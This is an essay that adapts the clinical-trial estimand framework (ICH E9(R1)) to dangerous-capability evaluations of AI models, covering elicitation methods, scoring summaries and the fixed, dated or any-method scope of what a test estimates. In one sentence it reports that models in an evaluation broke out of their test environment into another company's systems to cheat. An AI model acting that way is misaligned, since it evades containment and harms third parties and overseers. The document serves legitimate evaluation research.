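# Defining What a Dangerous-Capability Evaluation Estimates: The ICH E9(R1) Estimand Framework Applied to AI Capability Elicitation

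## Estimands in clinical trials and elicitation in AI testing

An estimand is the precisely described quantity that a study sets out to estimate. Statisticians have used the word for many years, and it entered drug regulation with the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as ICH E9(R1). The guideline comes from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where drug regulators and the pharmaceutical industry agree on common technical rules. Under the guideline, trial planners state in advance exactly which effect of a drug they mean to estimate, including how that effect takes account of patients who stop the drug, add another one or die.

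AI developers and governments test whether models have dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to break into computer networks. A model's score depends partly on the prompts, software and computing time the testers give it, so two teams can both measure the same model correctly and report very different scores. Drug regulators encountered similar disagreements years earlier, including in trials of diabetes medicines.

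### Why "the treatment effect" was ambiguous

A treatment effect compares what happens to patients on a treatment with what would have happened to the same patients without it, or on a different one. This definition becomes ambiguous when patients depart from the plan. *How the ICH E9 addendum around estimands may impact our clinical trials* (Bretz, 2017) illustrates the problem with three imaginary patients. The first takes whatever the trial assigns and scores 9 on the drug and 8 on placebo, so the effect is 1. The second would score 7 on placebo but would stop taking the drug, perhaps because of side effects, so it is unclear which score to compare with the 7. The third scores 7 on the drug. On placebo, the same patient would get too little benefit, switch to rescue medication (an additional drug given when the assigned treatment is not working) and finish at 6. The effect is 7 − 6 = 1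 only if the benefit of the rescue medication counts towards the placebo score.

A real dispute of this sort reached a public advisory committee of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2011. *Estimands* (Fletcher, 2015) recounted it for industry statisticians. Bristol-Myers Squibb and AstraZeneca had applied to sell dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug. Their main outcome was the change over 24 weeks in HbA1c, a blood measure that reflects average sugar levels over the previous two or three months. The companies excluded every measurement taken after a patient started rescue medication and replaced it with that patient's last earlier value. The FDA's reviewer considered this way of filling gaps outdated and ran another analysis using all the week-24 values, including those from patients who had started rescue medication, but called that approach "also imperfect".

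Fletcher and Bretz, who both sat on the working group for the new guideline, read this apparent argument about technique as an argument about two different quantities. The companies wanted to estimate the effect of dapagliflozin had no patient received rescue medication. The FDA's reviewer was comparing dapagliflozin plus rescue medication with a control treatment plus rescue medication. Neither side had written down its question, so the difference was obscured by the argument over how to handle "missing data". Bretz pointed out that some of those data were not missing.

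### What intention to treat settled

ICH's original E9 guideline of 1998 already included a rule for patients who depart from the plan. Under this rule, the intention-to-treat principle, analysts compare patients according to the treatment they were assigned, whatever treatment they went on to take. Randomisation makes the two groups alike at the start, apart from random variation, and removing patients because of something that happened during the trial can destroy that likeness. For example, if the sickest placebo patients turn to rescue medication and the analysts drop them, the remaining placebo patients look healthier than the whole group was, and the drug looks less effective.

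ICH separates three consequences of the intention-to-treat principle. The analysis should include all patients relevant to the question, keep them in the groups they were randomly assigned to, and use their measurements even if they stopped the treatment. Following the third means choosing to estimate the effect of a treatment policy, which is the effect of starting patients on the drug regardless of what happens afterwards. That effect matters to a health service deciding what to fund, but a patient who intends to take every dose may want to know the effect of taking the drug as prescribed.

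In some trials the policy question is clearly the less useful one. *The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of two ways of giving fluids during emergency bowel surgery, in which some patients have their operation cancelled after randomisation. The choice of fluid method cannot affect patients who never have the operation, so an intention-to-treat analysis that includes them pulls the measured difference towards zero. The intention-to-treat principle also does not supply a value for a patient who dies before the final measurement.

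The label could also mislead. Kahan and colleagues describe an asthma trial whose analysts worked "on an intention-to-treat basis" but treated all measurements after rescue medication as missing. Their statistical model then estimated, in effect, what those patients would have scored without the rescue medication. A reader who saw the label would probably have assumed that the result was the treatment's effect whether or not patients took rescue medication, and only someone who knew how the model worked could have found out otherwise.

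### From the 2010 report to the 2019 guideline

*The Estimands Framework and Causal Inference* (Drury, Bartlett and colleagues, 2024) traces the impetus for the new guideline to the National Research Council's report *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010). The report's first recommendation was that every trial protocol should define the trial's objectives, its "causal estimands of primary interest", and its outcomes, including how, when and on whom investigators will measure them. The National Research Council put this step before the choice of trial design, reasoning that investigators cannot design a trial well until they have specified the quantity it should estimate.

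ICH's Steering Committee endorsed a final concept paper for E9(R1) in October 2014, and the expert working group first met that November, according to PSI (2015), an association of statisticians in the pharmaceutical industry. The work plan that Fletcher presented aimed at adoption by late 2016. ICH released a draft for public consultation on 30 August 2017 and adopted the final text on 20 November 2019, three years later than planned. In the draft, ICH warned that teams end up with an ambiguous effect if they choose their outcomes and statistical methods before considering stopped treatment, and said they should consider stopped treatment first.

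In 2015 the working group's definition of an estimand had three parts: a population, an outcome and a "measure of intervention effect" that had to account for every complication. The 2017 draft added a separate part for the handling of events such as rescue medication. The final text added one for the treatment, because much of the confusion had been over whether "the drug" meant the drug alone or the drug with whatever followed it.

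Kahan and colleagues report that by January 2024, regulators in Europe, the United States, Canada, China and several other places required applications to include estimands. Good practice has been slower to follow. *Are estimands being correctly used?*, a review of UK research protocols, found about three protocols a year with estimands before the addendum and 23 in the year after its adoption, still under 1% of trials. Many of those protocols got the attributes wrong. A common mistake was to define the population as whichever patients would enter the analysis, which repeats the old confusion between the research question and the method used to answer it.

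### The order of work and the attributes

ICH lays out trial planning as a sequence. The planners begin with the trial's objective, such as finding out whether a drug lowers blood sugar in adults with type 2 diabetes, and turn it into an estimand. They then choose an estimator, the method of calculation, which produces a numerical estimate from the data. Finally, they run a sensitivity analysis to check whether the conclusion about the same estimand holds when the assumptions behind the estimator change. Planners may have to go back a step, since an estimand that no feasible trial could estimate reliably is of little use to a regulator. ICH rules out letting convenient data or a familiar method determine the question.

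An estimand has five attributes: the treatment and what it is compared to, the population of patients, the variable (the outcome for each patient), the handling of intercurrent events, and the population-level summary. The summary turns individual outcomes into one figure, such as a difference between two averages. Intercurrent events are events after the start of treatment that affect whether the measurement exists or what it means. ICH describes five strategies for handling them, and a trial may use different strategies for different events.

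Here are two estimands for an imaginary diabetes trial. They share three attributes.

| Attribute | Effect whatever rescue medication was taken | Effect had no rescue medication been available |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Drug or placebo, each with rescue medication as needed | Drug or placebo alone |
| Population | Adults with type 2 diabetes | Adults with type 2 diabetes |
| Variable | Fall in HbA1c after 24 weeks | Fall in HbA1c after 24 weeks |
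| Handling of rescue medication | Use the week-24 value regardless | Use the value the patient would have had without it |
| Summary | Difference between the two averages | Difference between the two averages |

The wording of the right-hand column needs care. ICH warns that a phrase like "if the patient does not take additional medication" could describe a patient who cannot get the medication or one who does not need it, and the two would have different blood sugar.

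### One trial, two answers

Suppose the trial enrols 200 patients, assigns 100 to each group, and measures all of them at week 24. All the numbers are invented for illustration. HbA1c figures are falls in percentage points, so a negative figure means a rise.

| Group | Patients | Measured fall | Assumed fall without rescue medication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug, no rescue medication | 90 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
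| Drug, rescue medication | 10 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Placebo, no rescue medication | 60 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Placebo, rescue medication | 40 | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The statistician needs only the measured values for the first estimand. The average fall is 1.0 in the drug group and (60 × 0.2 + 40 × 0.7) / 100 = 0.4 in the placebo group, where rescue medication accounts for much of the fall. The effect is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6.

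For the second estimand, the statistician replaces the measured values of the 50 patients on rescue medication, which are of no direct use, with the values in the last column. The drug group's average becomes (90 × 1.0 + 10 × 0.0) / 100 = 0.9 and the placebo group's becomes (60 × 0.2 − 40 × 0.3) / 100 = 0, so the effect is 0.9. If a regulator required an effect of at least 0.7, the drug would pass under the second estimand and fail under the first, even though nobody disputes the measurements.

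The last column is an assumption, and others are possible. A statistician might assume that patients on rescue medication would otherwise have done as well as the rest of their group, which gives 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. That is hard to believe, since these patients needed rescue medication because their blood sugar was too high. But 0.8 and 0.9 are estimates of the same quantity under different assumptions, so comparing them is a proper sensitivity analysis. Comparing 0.6 with 0.9 isn't, because they are estimates of different quantities. In 2011, the FDA's reviewer presented a comparison of this latter kind as a sensitivity analysis.

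The invented figures are plausible. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* (Keene, Lynggaard and colleagues, 2026) reports that in PIONEER 1, a trial of semaglutide tablets for diabetes, 19.7% of placebo patients took additional glucose-lowering medication, compared with 4.0% of those on the highest dose. The investigators reported two results for that dose at week 26. HbA1c fell by 1.1 percentage points more than on placebo when they included the effects of any other medication patients took, and by 1.4 points more when they estimated the effect the drug would have had if no patient had stopped taking it or used rescue medication.

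Statisticians still disagree about which kind of effect should be reported most prominently. Troxel and colleagues want medical journals to keep the main text for effects of the first kind, partly because the second kind rests on assumptions that no available data can check. Keene and colleagues reply that the first kind also needs uncheckable assumptions once patients leave a trial and nobody knows what they took next. This is a fair point, but it matters most in trials that lose many patients. When follow-up is nearly complete, as in the invented trial, the first kind requires less guesswork than the second.

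### Intercurrent events and missing data

Missing data are measurements that would be meaningful for a given estimand but that nobody collected. They can occur without an intercurrent event, as when a patient follows the treatment but skips the final visit. A patient who takes rescue medication and attends the final visit has had an intercurrent event but has no missing data. If a patient dies in week 6, there is no week-24 value, and Kahan and colleagues object to calling it missing because the word implies that somebody could have collected it.

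Whether a gap in the data counts as missing data depends on the estimand. Suppose the clinics in the invented trial had stopped measuring patients once they took rescue medication. For the first estimand, 50 of the 200 values would be missing and the statistician would have to model them, but no data directly required for the second estimand would be missing. The National Research Council had made a related distinction between treatment dropout, when a patient stops the assigned treatment, and analysis dropout, when the investigators lose the patient's data. It saw very little reason for much of the analysis dropout, and urged sponsors to keep collecting outcomes from patients who had stopped treatment.

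Better follow-up reduces missing data, and statistical models can cover some of what remains. For an intercurrent event, researchers must decide which question they want to answer, and a statistical model can't make that decision for them. ICH adds that these events are not defects to eliminate, because patients also stop drugs and add others in ordinary practice, and results from a trial that artificially prevents this may be less informative about that practice.

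### What a dangerous-capability evaluation is for

Many AI capabilities are now useful to attackers as well as defenders, and dangerous-capability evaluations are meant to inform decisions about release, safeguards and access. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 introduction from a Washington research institute, calls a capability dangerous, rather than just impressive, when it materially weakens a barrier between a particular actor and a particular harm. The evaluator therefore wants to know how much closer the model brings a given actor, such as a novice or a well-equipped laboratory, to a specified harmful outcome.

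The choice of outcome alone can change the answer. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people with only the internet. A trial with 153 participants in a working laboratory, using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on completing several stages of the practical work. In ICH E9(R1) terms, the two studies had different variables, and "the model helps novices with virology" is too vague to describe either result.

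Studies like these compare people with and without a model, much as a trial compares patients with and without a drug. Many other capability tests measure only a level of performance, such as the share of hacking tasks that a model completes. The idea of an estimand also applies to these tests. Kahan and colleagues note that researchers use the term in fields from descriptive epidemiology to prognostic modelling, where there may be no treatment to compare.

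### Capability elicitation

A model does not have one level of performance that a test simply reads off. CSIS lists prompts, tools, scaffolds (the software around the model), time and the user's expertise among the things that change it substantially. Capability elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task, and an elicitation method is one complete recipe for doing so. The recipe includes:

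- the prompt, with any instructions, background material or worked examples
- the tools, such as a command line, a web browser or a program for analysing code
- the agent software, which lets the model act in many steps by running its commands, returning the results to it and keeping its notes
- the computing budget, which limits how long the model can reason and how many attempts it gets
- any further training, for instance on solved tasks of the same type, or to stop the model from refusing

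The budget alone can greatly change a score. If a model solves a task with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.1, one attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and ten attempts produce at least one success about 65% of the time. The 65% figure is relevant for an attacker who can recognise a success and loses nothing by failing, while the 10% figure is relevant for an attacker whose first failure sets off an alarm.

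Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that solves at least 40 of 100 hacking tasks. One team gives the model a short prompt and a single attempt at each task, and it solves 15. Another team supplies a command line, agent software and ten attempts, and it solves 50. The first team reports that the model is below the threshold, and the second reports that it is above. Each team has measured one configuration, which is the model combined with a particular prompt, set of tools and budget. Without a description of the methods, a reader cannot tell which configuration produced a score, let alone what the model would do if someone equipped it differently.

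The first team's result may reflect under-elicitation, meaning that measured performance is below what the model could reach with better methods. Errors are mostly in this direction, because a failure may only show that the testers did not find the right help, while a genuine success shows that the model can do the task with the help it had. Running the first team's test on another thousand tasks would make the 15% more precise but would not correct under-elicitation. Whether 15% is wrong depends on what the team was trying to estimate. It is accurate for the model with a short prompt and one attempt, but far too low as an estimate of what a skilled attacker could get out of the model.

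Events during a test can also make its results harder to interpret, as rescue medication does in a trial. A server failure that wipes out a run leaves missing data, but when a model refuses a task or cheats, there is a result, and someone must decide how to count it. According to CSIS, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation had broken out of their test environment and into another company's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat.

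The dapagliflozin dispute became tractable once the parties could say that one of them meant the drug alone and the other meant the drug with rescue medication. The two teams in the hacking example are where those parties were in 2011, because both use the word "capability" but have not agreed on what quantity it refers to. Their test could measure performance under a listed set of elicitation methods, under the best methods known on a stated date, or under any method, including ones nobody has invented yet. Which of these should a dangerous-capability evaluation estimate?

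## Writing down what a capability test estimates

The scope of methods is only one part of the description of what a capability test estimates. Two evaluators could agree on it and still have different models, tasks or kinds of success in mind. According to Drury and colleagues, trial planners specify such details either in a table with a line for each attribute or in a paragraph that covers them all. An evaluator can use either format once each attribute has a counterpart in a capability test.

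### A counterpart for each attribute

ICH wrote its attributes for medicines, so the translation below is a proposal and carries none of the guideline's authority.

| In a clinical trial | In a capability test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Decision that the result will serve | Whether to add safeguards before release |
| No separate attribute | Model version | Final weights, with external filters off |
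| Treatment | Elicitation methods | Prompt, tools, agent software, computing budget, further training |
| Population of patients | Population of tasks | Intrusions into small company networks |
| Variable | Score on each run | Administrator access within six hours, yes or no |
| Handling of intercurrent events | Rules for refusals, cheating and similar events | A rule for each kind of event |
| Population-level summary | Summary across runs and tasks | Average share of runs that succeed |

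The decision comes first because it affects every other entry. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, starts with establishing the purpose of the test. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also put objectives first in the draft guidance it announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The purpose determines whether two models should get the same prompt. An evaluator comparing how they respond to one prompt must give both models that prompt, but an evaluator who wants to know what each model can do should look for the prompt that suits each one.

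A product name is not enough to identify the model version. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science points out that hosting companies can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one has compressed the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or accepts shorter inputs. The entry should also record whether the developer's safeguards were on.

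In a capability evaluation, the elicitation method takes the place of the treatment. Hernán, Stensrud and colleagues (2026), in *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making*, argue that trial planners should describe a treatment in enough detail to tell whether a patient kept to it. In their example, a patient who stops taking semaglutide because of a serious side effect has followed the plan if the plan says to stop in that case, but a patient who stops because he doesn't like his doctor has not. They criticise ICH for having planners consider intercurrent events, such as stopping treatment, before specifying the treatment. Their advice about detail carries over well to elicitation. If the written method says to rephrase a request up to three times after a refusal, a run in which the model refuses once and then answers the rephrased request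 is an ordinary one. The evaluator needs a further rule only for a model that refuses the original request and all three rephrasings.

In a capability test, the population is made up of tasks instead of patients. A trial can sample from a population that already exists, such as adults with type 2 diabetes, but there is no register of the hacking tasks an attacker might attempt. The evaluator therefore has to construct the population by specifying the kinds of network, the number of steps in an intrusion, whether solutions are public, and how much weight each kind of task carries.

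The variable is the score on a single run. The same run can succeed if the variable is "finds a vulnerability" and fail if it is "gains administrator access within six hours". The International Network warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to measure what a machine can score easily instead of what they wanted to know.

### Mean success, best of k and other summaries

Suppose two models attempt four hacking tasks, five times each, with these invented results.

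| Task | Model A, successes in 5 runs | Model B, successes in 5 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |

The runs support at least five summaries.

| Summary | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean success (share of all runs that succeed) | 50% | 30% |
| Tasks solved in most of the five runs | 50% | 0% |
| Best of two (average chance of a success in two runs) | 50% | 55% |
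| Best of five (tasks solved at least once) | 50% | 100% |
| Chance of solving any task, with one run at each | 100% | 77% |

Model A has the higher mean success rate, but Model B overtakes it when each model gets two attempts. The best-of-two figure for a task is the share of all possible pairs from its five runs that contain at least one success. If a task has c successes in n runs, the share of sets of k runs with at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. For Model B this gives 0.7 on tasks 1 and 2 and 0.4 on tasks 3 and 4, an average of 0.55. The 77% in the last line comes from 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.77, which treats the observed success rates as the true ones and the runs as independent.

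The simpler formula 1 − (1 − p)^k works for one task at a time. An evaluator who applied it to Model A's mean success of 50% would predict that five attempts solve 97% of tasks. The true figure is 50%, because more attempts don't help with a task the model never solves.

The right summary depends on how the system would be used. A company that wants to know how often an automated assistant will do its job needs the mean. Best of k suits an attacker who loses nothing by failing. Success on any task suits an attacker who needs to get into one network and doesn't care which, but it depends heavily on the task population, since adding tasks can raise the figure but never lower it. The International Network advises evaluators to report both the metric and how they combined repeated runs, because the choice changes what they are measuring.

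### Binette and Reiter's scheme for machine learning

Two statisticians at Duke University had already adapted the ICH framework to machine learning in general. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, have the evaluator begin with an objective and a subject, which may be a trained model, a training procedure or a whole system. The evaluator then defines the estimand through four components:

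- the scope, or population, that the evaluation should cover
- the strategy for acquiring data and handling problems with it
- the metric, which scores each element of the population
- the aggregation, which combines the scores into a summary

The estimator and a way to express uncertainty come afterwards, as in a trial.

Binette and Reiter give intercurrent events no component of their own. They define them in a footnote and cover what they call analogous issues, such as missing labels and disagreement among human annotators, under data handling. They find such an issue in earlier work by Binette and others, which assessed a system for working out which patents belong to the same inventor. The annotators started from the system's own groupings and corrected the mistakes they noticed, so the score measured the distance between the system's output and a corrected version of it. Binette and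 Reiter say the evaluators should have named this quantity as the estimand instead of mentioning a possible bias as a caveat.

Their case for the framework rests on three examples of rank reversal, which occurs when an evaluation puts the worse of two models first.

In one example, Binette and Reiter trained a linear model and a decision tree to predict house prices in 20,640 Californian districts from the 1990 census, using 2,000 randomly chosen districts. The linear model was much worse, with a typical error of about $200,000 against $74,000. They then compared the models by leave-one-out cross-validation, a standard method that tests a model on each data point after training it on all the others. Over 50,000 repetitions, it picked the wrong model 75.3% of the time. The linear model sometimes predicted prices of minus several million dollars for a few districts with extreme values, and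 most training samples did not contain these districts, so cross-validation missed the errors. The method was nearly unbiased, meaning its estimates were about right on average across all samples, but the estimate from any one sample could still be far off. The failure rate also depends on the target. It falls to 66% if the evaluator wants the average error over all possible training samples instead of the error of the model actually trained.

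The clustering example uses 400 photographs of 40 people. Two programs, Model A and Model B, grouped the photographs by person, and Binette and Reiter scored the programs on whether they put the right pairs of photographs together. On the full set, Model A scored 0.87 and Model B 0.73. When Binette and Reiter scored only the photographs of 10 randomly chosen people, Model B scored higher than Model A 66% of the time. The smaller sets contain 10 matching pairs for every 100 non-matching ones, compared with about 2.3 in the full set, so the programs have relatively fewer chances to group two different people by mistake.

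The third example compares two language models that are now long out of date. On a benchmark of formatting instructions, Llama 2 7b succeeded on 88% of easy questions and 36% of hard ones, and Mistral 7b instruct v0.1 on 80% and 45%. These rates imply that Llama 2 does better overall if easy questions make up more than about 53% of the total, and Mistral does better below that. Nobody had defined the population of formatting tasks, so there was no correct proportion of easy questions. Binette and Reiter recommend defining the population, for instance through a set of prompt templates from which the evaluator generates questions.

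These examples make a good case for defining the population, but the scheme has no component for elicitation effort. An evaluator could describe the prompt and tools as part of the subject, but the four components don't require it. Putting prompt templates in the population can also understate a dangerous capability, because the result is averaged over prompts. Suppose three prompts give success rates of 10%, 20% and 60%. The average is 30%, which is informative about users who write whatever comes to mind, but an attacker who tests all three will keep the one that works 60% of the time.

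### These questions, or questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one "accuracy". Benchmark accuracy is performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is performance on all potential questions similar to those in the benchmark.

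The same average can serve as an estimate of both, but the uncertainty differs. If an evaluator cares only about these 100 questions, the remaining uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently on different runs. If the 100 questions stand for a larger population, another 100 might have been easier or harder. With n tasks and m runs of each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in an average) is roughly

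- √(W / nm) for benchmark accuracy
- √(B / n + W / nm) for generalized accuracy

where W is the average variance between runs of the same task and B is the variance between tasks in the model's true success rate.

Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 tasks and never solves the others. B is 0.25 and W is zero, so its benchmark accuracy is exactly 50%, while its generalized accuracy has a standard error of 5 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 60%. A developer with a threshold of 45% could say that the model exceeds it on these tasks, but could not confidently say the same about similar tasks. More runs per task wouldn't narrow the interval, because only adding tasks can reduce B / n. If the model instead solved every task half the time, five runs per task would give both benchmark and generalized accuracy a standard error of 2.2 points.

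Keller and colleagues tested their methods on simulated data and on 22 leading language models, using GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in several languages). According to NIST's summary of *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. The usual shortcut, which divides the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but needlessly wide ones for benchmark accuracy.

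The report also recommends generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. A simple one sets the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), equal to the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and assumes that the difficulties follow a common distribution, usually a bell curve. The statistician can then use all the AI models' results to learn about each question. On GPQA-Diamond, this method gave accuracy estimates similar to plain averages, with narrower intervals, but required more assumptions. Mixed models also divide the variation into the parts called B and W above. Some of the tested models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one with word problems about small tables and the other with logical arguments. Their answers to each table question were more consistent from run to run than their answers to each logic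 question, but their success varied more between table questions.

Neither kind of accuracy covers elicitation, since the two definitions differ only in the questions they include. Generalized accuracy is meaningful only if the benchmark resembles a random sample from a wider population of questions, and many benchmarks do not. *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do* (Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than a quarter relied on convenience sampling, meaning that their makers took whatever questions were easy to get.

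### Capabilities as dispositions

Voudouris and colleagues would not be satisfied with better sampling, because they argue that a capability is a disposition, a stable property that consists in what a system would do under various conditions. An untouched wine glass is fragile, for example, because it would break if someone struck it hard enough. A test score is a manifestation of the capability in a few situations. They write the capability itself as a function, p(v | π, θ), the probability of a behaviour v given the relevant features π of the situation and the properties θ of the system.

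They show what is wrong with reporting an average by imagining someone with no theory of heat who wants to measure the temperature of a cup of tea. This person dips in several tubes of unknown liquids, a piece of chocolate and a couple of hands, finds that five of the eight indicators react, and concludes that the temperature is 62.5%. The figure would tend to rise with hotter tea, but it would also change with a different set of indicators, and it gives no basis for predictions outside the range those indicators cover.

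A capability test can have the same fault. Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of intrusions that take one exploit, 50% of those that take two and 10% of those that take three. It scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of each, and 78% on a test in which eight tasks out of ten take one exploit, one takes two and one takes three. The three success rates are more informative than either average, and a reader can apply them to a new mixture of tasks.

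The dispositional account would change several entries in the attribute list. The model entry must say whether the subject is the base model or the deployed system with its filters, because filters can block a capability without removing it, just as a fragile glass in a protective box is still fragile. The task entry should describe the features that make tasks difficult, chosen before the test. For cyberattacks, Voudouris and colleagues suggest the complexity of the exploit chain, the novelty of the vulnerability and the specialised knowledge required. The summary becomes a curve showing how success falls as task demands rise. Voudouris and colleagues also list the available tools and deliberation time among the conditions that may matter, so an evaluator could also plot success against elicitation effort.

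Voudouris and colleagues have similar doubts about statistical models that infer difficulty from the answers alone. In such a model, a question counts as difficult because the tested systems failed it, and its estimated difficulty can shift when someone adds stronger systems to the data. This objection applies to interpreting the abilities in NIST's mixed models as capabilities, but much less to the confidence intervals for accuracy. Voudouris and colleagues propose expert judgement as one way to rate tasks in advance, but it may be a poor guide. In NIST's results, the question writers' difficulty labels on GPQA-Diamond were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the 22 models.

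Voudouris and colleagues admit that nobody yet has a mature theory of what makes tasks difficult for AI systems, and they illustrate their approach only with toy examples about arithmetic and honesty. They hope such a theory would let evaluators extrapolate from harmless tasks to dangerous ones they cannot ethically run, much as engineers estimate the strength of a material without breaking it. They are too dismissive of elicitation, which they say produces anecdotes. A single genuine intrusion by a model may be all a developer needs to decide on safeguards, even though it is little evidence of where the model's performance drops off.

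### One arm instead of two

Hernán and colleagues observe that almost all quantities used in clinical and regulatory decisions are contrasts between treatment strategies. Most capability tests have a single arm, and the evaluator wants to know a level of performance or a maximum. ICH says its principles also apply to single-arm trials, so the attribute list is still usable, but a single-arm test loses some of the protection that a comparison provides.

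Errors that affect both arms of a trial partly cancel in the difference. Suppose that 10 of 100 hacking tasks are unsolvable because they are broken, and that two models would succeed on 50% and 40% of the working tasks. They will score 45% and 36% overall. The difference is 9 points instead of 10, but the first model's score is 5 points too low, which could put it on the wrong side of a threshold.

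An evaluator can also reset a model and run it on the same task with a different prompt, whereas a patient who took the drug cannot go back and take the placebo over the same 24 weeks. This makes comparing two elicitation methods much easier than comparing two drugs.

The analogy between elicitation method and treatment is weakest when the evaluator wants to estimate a model's maximum capability. Doctors will mostly use a drug as its label directs, so investigators can test that use. But attackers will use any method that works, including ones the evaluator never tried.

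Uplift studies, such as the two virology studies that CSIS cites, do have the second arm. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) is a request for public comment on draft guidance for evaluating uplift. The estimand for an uplift study needs a population of participants as well as a population of tasks. Voudouris and colleagues object that the outcome may depend more on the participants than on the model, for example on the team's size, motivation and knowledge of how to get round safeguards. An evaluator who specifies the participants can still answer a useful question, though the answer describes those people using that model.

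### An estimand in one paragraph

Binette and Reiter want the components of an estimand at the front of a report, where readers will see them, and not in footnotes and caveats. For an invented cybersecurity test with one arm, the statement might read:

> The developer of Model M will add safeguards before release if the model's probability of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts, averaged over a population of tasks, is 40% or more. The model is the version with the final weights of 1 November 2026, without external filters. The elicitation methods are **[SCOPE OF METHODS: TO BE DECIDED]**. The tasks are intrusions into simulated company networks of 10 to 50 machines. Each task requires two, three or four exploits in sequence and has no published solution. The average gives equal weight to each sequence length. An attempt succeeds if, within six hours, the model copies a file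 that only an administrator can read. The annex to the test plan specifies how refusals and cheating count.

Until someone fills the blank, two teams could accept every other word of this paragraph and still disagree about whether Model M reaches 40%.

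## Fixed methods, best known methods or any method

The statement about Model M still has a blank for the scope of methods. An evaluator could fill it with any of these:

- a fixed-method target: "the two methods described in the annex"
- a dated target: "every method known on 1 November 2026 that costs no more than $500 per task"
- an any-method target: "any method, including methods that nobody has invented yet"

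Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that treating a score as evidence of capability presupposes some account of what being capable means. Filling in the blank makes part of that account explicit. Symbols help because, as Drury and colleagues point out, causal inference can define an estimand with a mathematical precision that ICH's descriptive attributes aren't meant to provide. The names and formulas below are proposals, not established terms.

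### Three definitions

Let s(m, x) be the chance that the model succeeds at task x under elicitation method m. The model is fixed and m varies. For Model M, success means copying the protected file at least once in ten attempts. *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) uses similar notation for improving agent software. It holds the language model and its tools fixed, varies the code that connects them (the harness), and assigns each harness a success rate on a set of tasks. In s(m, x), m covers the whole elicitation method, so the tools can vary too.

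Let S(m) be the average of s(m, x) over the task population, with the weights given in the statement. Then:

- The fixed-method target is the highest S(m) among the methods in a list, L.
- The dated target is the highest S(m) among K, the methods that are known on date t and cost no more than budget B.
- The any-method target is the least upper bound of S(m) over U, the set of all methods.

The least upper bound is the smallest number that no method's score exceeds. The any-method target uses it because there may be no best method. If successive improvements to a prompt gave scores of 60%, 65%, 67.5% and so on, with each gain half the previous one, the scores would approach 70% without reaching it, and the least upper bound would be 70%.

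If every listed method is known on date t and fits the budget, then L is part of K, and K is part of U. Adding methods to a set cannot lower the best score in it, so

max S(m) over L ≤ max S(m) over K ≤ least upper bound of S(m) over U.

The first inequality can fail if the list contains a method from outside K. For example, if a developer lists a method that costs $5,000 per task and the dated target allows only $500, the fixed-method target could be the higher of the two. All three targets must also use the same model version, tasks and definition of success.

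### Above the threshold and below it

Suppose the threshold is 50% and a listed method has a true average of 60%. The fixed-method target is then at least 60%, and so are the dated and any-method targets, so the evaluator doesn't need to choose among them to conclude that the threshold is exceeded. If the best listed method averages 35%, the fixed-method target is below the threshold, but each of the other two could be anywhere from 35% to 100%. A measured score above the threshold under listed methods shows that all three targets exceed it only if the margin is larger than chance error and the successes are genuine.

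*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an early case in which a low score rose sharply with a new method. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. (A buffer overflow is a programming error that lets an attacker write data where it doesn't belong.) A project called Naptime then gave the same model new agent software, and it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several attempts. With a threshold of 50%, a verdict of "below" would have been right for the original method but wrong for the any-method target. Only the 71% isolates the effect of the new software, because the 100% also reflects the additional attempts.

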